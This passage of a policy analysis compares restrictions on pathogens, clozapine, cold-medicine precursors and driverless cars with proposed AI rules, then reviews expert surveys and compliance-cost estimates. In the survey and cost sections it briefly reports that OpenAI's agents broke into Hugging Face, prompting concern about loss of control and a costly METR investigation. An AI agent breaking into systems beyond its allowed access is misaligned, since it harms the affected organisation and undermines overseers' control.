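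At first the same controls applied to every listed biological agent, however dangerous. A 2010 executive order required officials to identify the most dangerous ones, and a panel chose 13 for stricter security. The rules then fit the risks better, but the change added requirements for those 13 and removed few for the others.

The law also requires officials to review the list every two years (Federal Register, 2024), but they can take much longer to act on a review. The Agriculture Department's animal and plant health agency, APHIS (2024), asked for comments on dropping several agents in March 2020 and did not formally propose it until January 2024. Five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that infect livestock and people, stayed on the list until January 2025, nearly five years after the request for comments. In announcing their removal, APHIS acknowledged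 that the rules limit the amount and types of research on treatments.

### A blood count before every prescription

Clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia and lowers the risk of suicide more than similar drugs do, according to The Medical Letter (2025). It can also cause severe *neutropenia*, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Regular blood tests can catch the problem early.

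In 2015 the FDA set up a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, a type of safety programme, for clozapine. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol. Patients had blood tests weekly at first, then every two weeks and eventually every month, and the results went into a database (Brown (2025), in *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia*). Pharmacists had to check the result before handing over the drug, so a missing record could interrupt treatment even if the patient's blood was normal.

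The FDA's advisers voted 14–1 in November 2024 to end the programme (Psychiatric News, *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS*, 2025), and it ended on 13 June 2025. The FDA (2025) used 20 years of data from several health systems to review whether the risk had changed since the drug's approval in 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how far they monitored patients' blood. It did not claim that clozapine had become safer. The risk was still highest in the first 18 weeks and never fell to zero, but doctors knew much more about it, and guidelines and training now covered it. The advisers wanted the blood tests to continue but concluded that enrolment and reporting were no longer necessary. Patients and carers had also told them that the programme sometimes blocked access to the drug.

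The FDA's announcement gives no figures for the infections the programme prevented or the patients it kept off clozapine. A hypothetical example shows why both matter. Suppose that for every 10,000 patients, the pharmacist's check saves one more life a year than ordinary monitoring would, and that going without clozapine raises a patient's yearly risk of suicide by half a percentage point. The check then causes more deaths than it prevents if it keeps more than 200 of every 10,000 patients off the drug.

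The comparison is with ordinary monitoring because that is what remains when the programme ends. A restriction can save many lives when a danger is new but very few once people have learned to manage it. The benefit of some AI restrictions might shrink in the same way, for example if software companies get much faster at fixing flaws. It would not shrink this way for restrictions on users who intend harm, because they are not trying to prevent it, as clozapine's doctors and patients all were with infections.

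### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

Rules on chemical precursors, the ingredients of illegal drugs, do target people who intend harm. Methamphetamine producers usually need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also in cold medicines. In mid-1995 the American government disrupted the supply of these precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but they found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

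The disruption worked at first because a few companies distributed most of the precursors. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and drug arrests had mostly returned to theirs after about 18 months. Producers had apparently found other sources.

Congress had been closing such gaps one at a time. It regulated bulk powder in 1988, some tablets in 1993 and larger sales of other products in 1996, but exempted blister packs, the foil sheets that hold individual pills. After each law, producers switched to whatever was still unregulated, and eventually to ordinary cold medicine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine of this kind people could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or locked away. Most also required identification, and many required a logbook of buyers.

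States adopted the limits at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had them with states that did not yet. The limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories discovered by police by 36%, and domestic production capacity by about a quarter. This was a gain, because these laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste. But the price of methamphetamine did not rise, and the share of positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals did not fall measurably.

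Imports are the likely explanation. The Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that American laboratories making less than ten pounds at a time supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine used in 2004. Removing a quarter of that supply would cut the total by about 9%, an amount Mexican producers could replace. Dobkin and colleagues cite evidence that imports from Mexico rose around the time of the new laws.

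Later results were worse. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56% to 92%, according to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder* credits the limits with a few years of declining use, but Dobkin and colleagues' comparison does not support this. The same paper reports that use then rose by 195% from 2010 to 2018. Midgette and Reuter (2024) write that synthetic drugs are harder to control partly because producers can choose from many substitute precursors.

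Dobkin and colleagues mention the burden on shops, manufacturers and people with colds but do not measure it. The burden on each buyer was probably small, because buyers could still get the medicine by showing identification. Some states later required a prescription or proposed to, and getting one takes more time and money.

Open-weight AI models could have a similar effect to Mexican imports. Counting laboratories would have made the cold-medicine limits look like a success, and counting blocked requests to one AI model could mislead in the same way if attackers are using another.

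### Driverless cars in California

Permits for driverless cars are the closest parallel to the staged release of an AI model. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has issued them in three stages: testing with a human driver in the seat, testing without one, and public deployment. A company needs separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Permits can restrict the cars to certain streets, speeds, hours and weather, so a company can start with easy conditions and apply for harder ones.

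California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, and the federal government has since 2021 (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute, found hundreds of duplicate records in the federal data, along with minor bumps that no human driver would report. Of 736 genuine crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 with the automation switched on, only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police.

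The largest gap is that companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Cruise had 50 of the more serious crashes and Waymo had 89. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but Cruise's mileage is missing from the data, so IIHS could not say which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. California's permits may have contributed to the two-year gap between Phoenix and San Francisco, but San Francisco is also harder to drive in. Waymo calculates that human drivers there have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The company's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271 million miles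 without a driver, 55% of them in California, so staged permits did not prevent a large service there.

IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash rate was 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures, through June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo compares its cars with humans on similar streets, but it chose the method. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

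Cruise's case shows how regulators can use permits to respond to a crash. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless services throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024.

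The earlier permit stages had not revealed the fault that led the car to drag someone. But the state could suspend one company without stopping the other, so San Francisco still had driverless taxis. The suspension also strengthened the duty to report crashes, because a company that misled officials could lose its permits. By contrast, a developer that misleads California about an AI model risks a fine but can keep selling the model.

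### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars could cost many lives. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some of their scenarios, the earlier start saved hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Slightly safer cars prevent some deaths at once, and experience on the road helps companies improve them.

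Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer could replace them all today. Cars that are 90% safer will be ready in five years either way. Switching now would result in 450 deaths over those five years, compared with 500 if the city waited. If early use also brought the better cars forward by a year, it would save another 80 lives.

A rule requiring 75% fewer crashes would have kept Waymo's cars off the road if officials counted all the crashes in IIHS's study, but not if they counted only those with injuries. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars now prevent one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days and about thirteen crashes with any injury each week. If that is right, and human drivers would cover the same miles instead, suspending the whole fleet for sixty days would lead to about 110 more crashes with injuries, including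 seven or eight with serious or fatal injuries.

Kalra and Groves's argument works only if officials know that the cars are safer than human drivers. If they are wrong, early release adds deaths. Every car in a fleet may also run the same software, so a fault can recur across a city before engineers correct it. Staged permits reduce both problems by limiting the number of cars and the conditions they drive in while evidence accumulates. For AI, the argument is strongest where people can count the harm, such as coding errors, and is of little help with rare catastrophes.

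### Which restrictions kept most of the benefit

| Regime | Scope | Waiting by honest users | Review | Alternatives for evaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Listed pathogens, with a stricter tier since the 2010 order | Months for some staff | Every two years, but slow to change rules | Many pathogens exist in nature |
| Clozapine | One drug, but every patient | A check each time they collected it | Ended after ten years | Few people wanted to evade it |
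| Cold-medicine limits | All buyers | A short check at the counter | Changed after evasion | Imports and other precursors |
| Driverless cars | Each company, place and set of conditions | Years for the full sequence | At each new stage | Hard to hide a car on a public road |

Limiting a restriction to a narrow area helps only when the restriction matches the risk. The clozapine programme covered a single drug but was still a heavy burden, because patients who had taken it safely for years had to keep proving that it was safe for them. California's permits matched risk more closely because they distinguished between companies and between driving conditions.

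The select agent programme issued all 197 of its final inspection reports on time in 2024, in 16 days on average, according to APHIS. Prompt reports help a laboratory that already has approval, but not a new employee waiting months for clearance. Still, a slow check that people pass once may burden them less than a quick one they face every week. For AI, this favours vetting an organisation once over filtering each of its requests, provided someone watches for misuse by approved users.

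The evidence for scheduled review is weaker. The removal of *Brucella* took nearly five years despite a two-year review schedule. The FDA ended the clozapine programme after a review that measured what doctors were already doing. Besides a start date, a review probably needs a deadline for the decision and data on people who went without the product.

A restriction prevents more harm when evaders lack alternatives, but that does little to preserve the benefit for honest users. People with colds could still buy the medicine, but many patients with severe schizophrenia had no equivalent to clozapine. The 1995 disruption shows that even a very effective restriction can lose its effect within months once evaders find a substitute. Officials therefore have to keep checking whether a restriction still prevents enough harm to justify what honest users give up.

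## Surveys and cost estimates

The rules for pathogens, medicines and driverless cars have been in force long enough for their results to be studied, but most AI rules are new or only proposed. Researchers have therefore asked experts which AI rules they expect to work, and officials, supporters and critics have estimated their likely costs.

### What experts expect to work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Uuk and colleagues picked out eight as priorities.

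| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside checks of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
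| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filters for dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

Almost two thirds of the experts also put third-party audits among the ten measures that would work best together.

The eight priorities do not include limits on tools, staged release or identity checks on users. Several experts thought that restricting tools and autonomy would help against biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but they doubted that companies would give up profitable functions. One wanted restrictions to target dangerous scenarios instead of whole functions. This fits the experiments in which banning whole tools worked worse than limiting how an agent could use them. Some experts pointed out that an attacker could respond to staged release by waiting for the full release. Experts called identity checks infeasible more often than any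 other measure, though only 9% did so.

The sample probably leans towards supporters of regulation. Uuk and colleagues chose whom to invite, partly from their own professional networks, and a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey. Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry. About one in nine of the invited industry experts took part, compared with more than one in four of the others. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The experts also rated risks outside their own fields. Only 12 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so most ratings of those risks probably came from non-specialists.

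Even a perfect sample would not have shown how large an effect the experts expected. Suppose 91 of 100 experts think one measure would cut a risk by 2%, and 60 of 100 think another would halve it, while the rest expect no effect in either case. More experts agree that the first measure would work, but on average they expect it to cut the risk by only 1.8%, compared with 30% for the second. Uuk and colleagues also did not ask about costs, and they warn that an expert who thinks a measure would work does not necessarily want it.

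They told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it. California cannot assume this because it has too few people who can evaluate models.

The measures in the survey were also stronger than existing laws. Uuk and colleagues defined incident reporting to include near misses, most of which California's SB 53 leaves out. They also combined it with sharing information about security threats, so the survey does not show how much experts supported each part. The audits in the survey would assess a model's safety before release. Illinois will instead require an annual audit of whether the developer has complied with the state's law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is the only audit that an American state has so far made compulsory for frontier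 developers, and the 62–87% support for audits in the survey does not apply to it.

The survey dates from August 2024, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Its four risks did not include loss of control over a model, which has become a more pressing concern since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Two newer studies cover related ground but do not update these results, because neither asked experts how much harm a rule would prevent. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found that 12 of 13 documents on reducing AI risk mentioned testing or auditing, while staged release came up much less often. These counts measure how popular an idea is among people who write such documents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a questionnaire for 44 AI risk professionals about how they keep up with incidents and whether they need better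 statistics. Two thirds had already taken part in the project's consultations, so they may have been unusually interested in it.

### What compliance costs a developer

Reporting is the least burdensome part of the regime. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report quarterly on their largest training runs and computing clusters, including how they protect their models and what their safety tests found. The department estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours of work a year across zero to 15 companies (Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

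With 15 companies, that comes to 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one person. At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assumed for a lawyer, each company would spend about $33,000. That would be less than 0.01% of revenue even for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large in California. The estimate covers answering the department's questions, but not running the tests behind the answers.

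Industry groups said the estimate was much too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, checked it by asking three chatbots to act as a compliance officer. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, concluded from these and similar results for California's privacy rules that officials tend to underestimate compliance costs.

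The chatbots' answers are weak evidence for that, because they are guesses about work no company had yet done. The official figure also depends on the number of companies. If only five had to report, the same 5,000 hours would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate. Rinehart also cites a much higher figure, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Even the top of that range is only about 0.16% of $500 million.

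Testing and outside evaluation cost more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest version of the European rules then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California now uses, the estimate has three parts:

- €644,000 for five extra staff to test the model for just over five months
- €410,000 for outside evaluation
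- €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

The €1.4 million total is 0.07% of the €2 billion that The Future Society thought a developer would have to invest in such a model. It is about 0.3% of $500 million in revenue, or about 2% if the company released six such models a year.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its choice of comparison makes the cost look smaller. Nearly all of the €2 billion is the purchase price of chips and other hardware, which the company can reuse. If the same hardware trained ten models, compliance would cost about 0.6% of the investment in each. But some assumptions raise the estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first.

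The allowance for outside evaluation may still be too low for models that act as agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. The tokens alone therefore cost about as much as The Future Society had allowed for a whole evaluation. Investigating a major breach takes more work than a routine audit, but routine audits of agents may also involve reading enormous records of what the agents did.

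*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both repeat a much higher estimate, that the EU AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. The second paper traces this figure to a 2021 study, published three years before the Act came into force. For a €2 billion model, 17% would be €340 million, which is implausible. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also cites estimates of up to €400,000 per system, which is about 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million project but 0.02% of a €2 billion one. Much of the compliance work is the same regardless of model size, so percentages from small projects do not apply to frontier developers.

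Total costs also rise quickly when a rule covers businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. California's economists estimated that new rules on automated decisions would cost each affected business $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year. Because 13,000 to 52,000 businesses might have to comply, they put the total at $835 million, according to Rinehart.

### The missing cost of waiting

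None of these totals includes the cost of waiting, which could easily be the largest cost. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10%, and a review delays it by two months. A company that earns $500 million a year would lose about $8 million in sales, roughly five times The Future Society's estimate for compliance. One that earns $20 billion would lose $333 million, or about 200 times the estimate. The lost profit would be smaller in both cases, because the company would also save the expense of serving those customers. These figures exclude the customers' own losses.

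Low estimates of paperwork costs are therefore a fair argument for disclosure rules and annual audits, which let a company release its model while it complies, but not for a mandatory wait before every release.

The estimates also leave out the cost of changing how a company works, which was probably most of the total cost when American mines had to disclose their safety records to investors. If an AI developer responded to an audit by isolating its test environments or monitoring its agents more closely, those improvements could cost far more than the audit.

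### Would audits make buyers more confident?

Audits might offset some of their cost by speeding up adoption. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses, investors and insurers cannot verify what developers claim about safety, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. An auditor could examine the evidence in private and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

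How much an audit would increase adoption depends on why buyers are hesitating. Suppose 60 out of 100 hospitals do not use an AI system. Twenty doubt that it is safe, 25 lack the staff to introduce it and 15 have no use for it. A convincing audit could win over at most the 20 that doubt its safety. If the audit found a serious fault, adoption would fall, and patients would probably be better off.

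Surveys of businesses can test the claim only if they separate these reasons. An answer like "risk" or "regulation" could mean that a manager distrusts the model, fears a lawsuit or cannot tell what the law requires. An audit directly addresses distrust of the model and might help with the fear of a lawsuit, but uncertainty about the law calls for clearer rules. Lack of skill can also delay a business that has decided to use AI, and an audit would not shorten the months of practice its staff may need.

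Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI, and to clarify which AI risks insurance covers, so that developers have more reason to commission audits. This suggests that buyers are not yet demanding audits very strongly, since developers would already have a strong reason if many banks and hospitals were refusing to buy unaudited models. But buyers might want audits and still not pay extra for them because they cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Accrediting auditors, which Brundage and colleagues also propose, would help with that. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they have a professional interest in AI audits.

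California's new audit laws will not settle the matter, because a developer might pay for an audit to protect itself in court, whether or not its customers care. An audit can reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The laws also bar auditors from work where a financial interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. Buyers might reasonably ask how that rule applies when a developer pays for an investigator's computing, as OpenAI did for METR.

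An experiment would provide better evidence than the number of audits. Researchers could show hospital purchasing managers the same AI product, randomly give half of them an independent audit report, and record how many in each group go on to try or buy the product. Some of the reports should be unfavourable, to check whether buyers respond to an audit's findings or just to its existence.

Other parts of the regime could reduce confidence, as the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 did among security managers. An annual audit on a known date is unlikely to have that effect.

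### What voters say

In an NBC exit poll during the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. They see this as an apparent mandate for lawmakers to address AI policy.

The poll is poor evidence that voters would accept slower AI. It combined AI with data centers, so someone worried about a noisy building or a higher electricity bill counts the same as someone worried about a cyberattack. A voter who wanted more data centers for the jobs would count too. The result also doesn't show how long a delay people would tolerate.

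Some business leaders have been more specific. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The group's members chose to join, so its position may not be typical of business.

A useful poll question would state both the delay and the expected gain. The question "Should companies slow down AI to make it safer?" assumes that slowing down works, and most people would find it hard to say no. "Would you wait two months for a better medical assistant if the extra testing had a one in ten chance of finding a serious fault?" makes people weigh a benefit against a loss. Someone could sensibly answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

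People also do not always act on their stated preferences. For example, participants who asked to decide on an AI agent's risky actions themselves then approved most of the risky actions they had not requested. Voters who favour a delay in principle may feel differently about delaying a tool they are waiting for.
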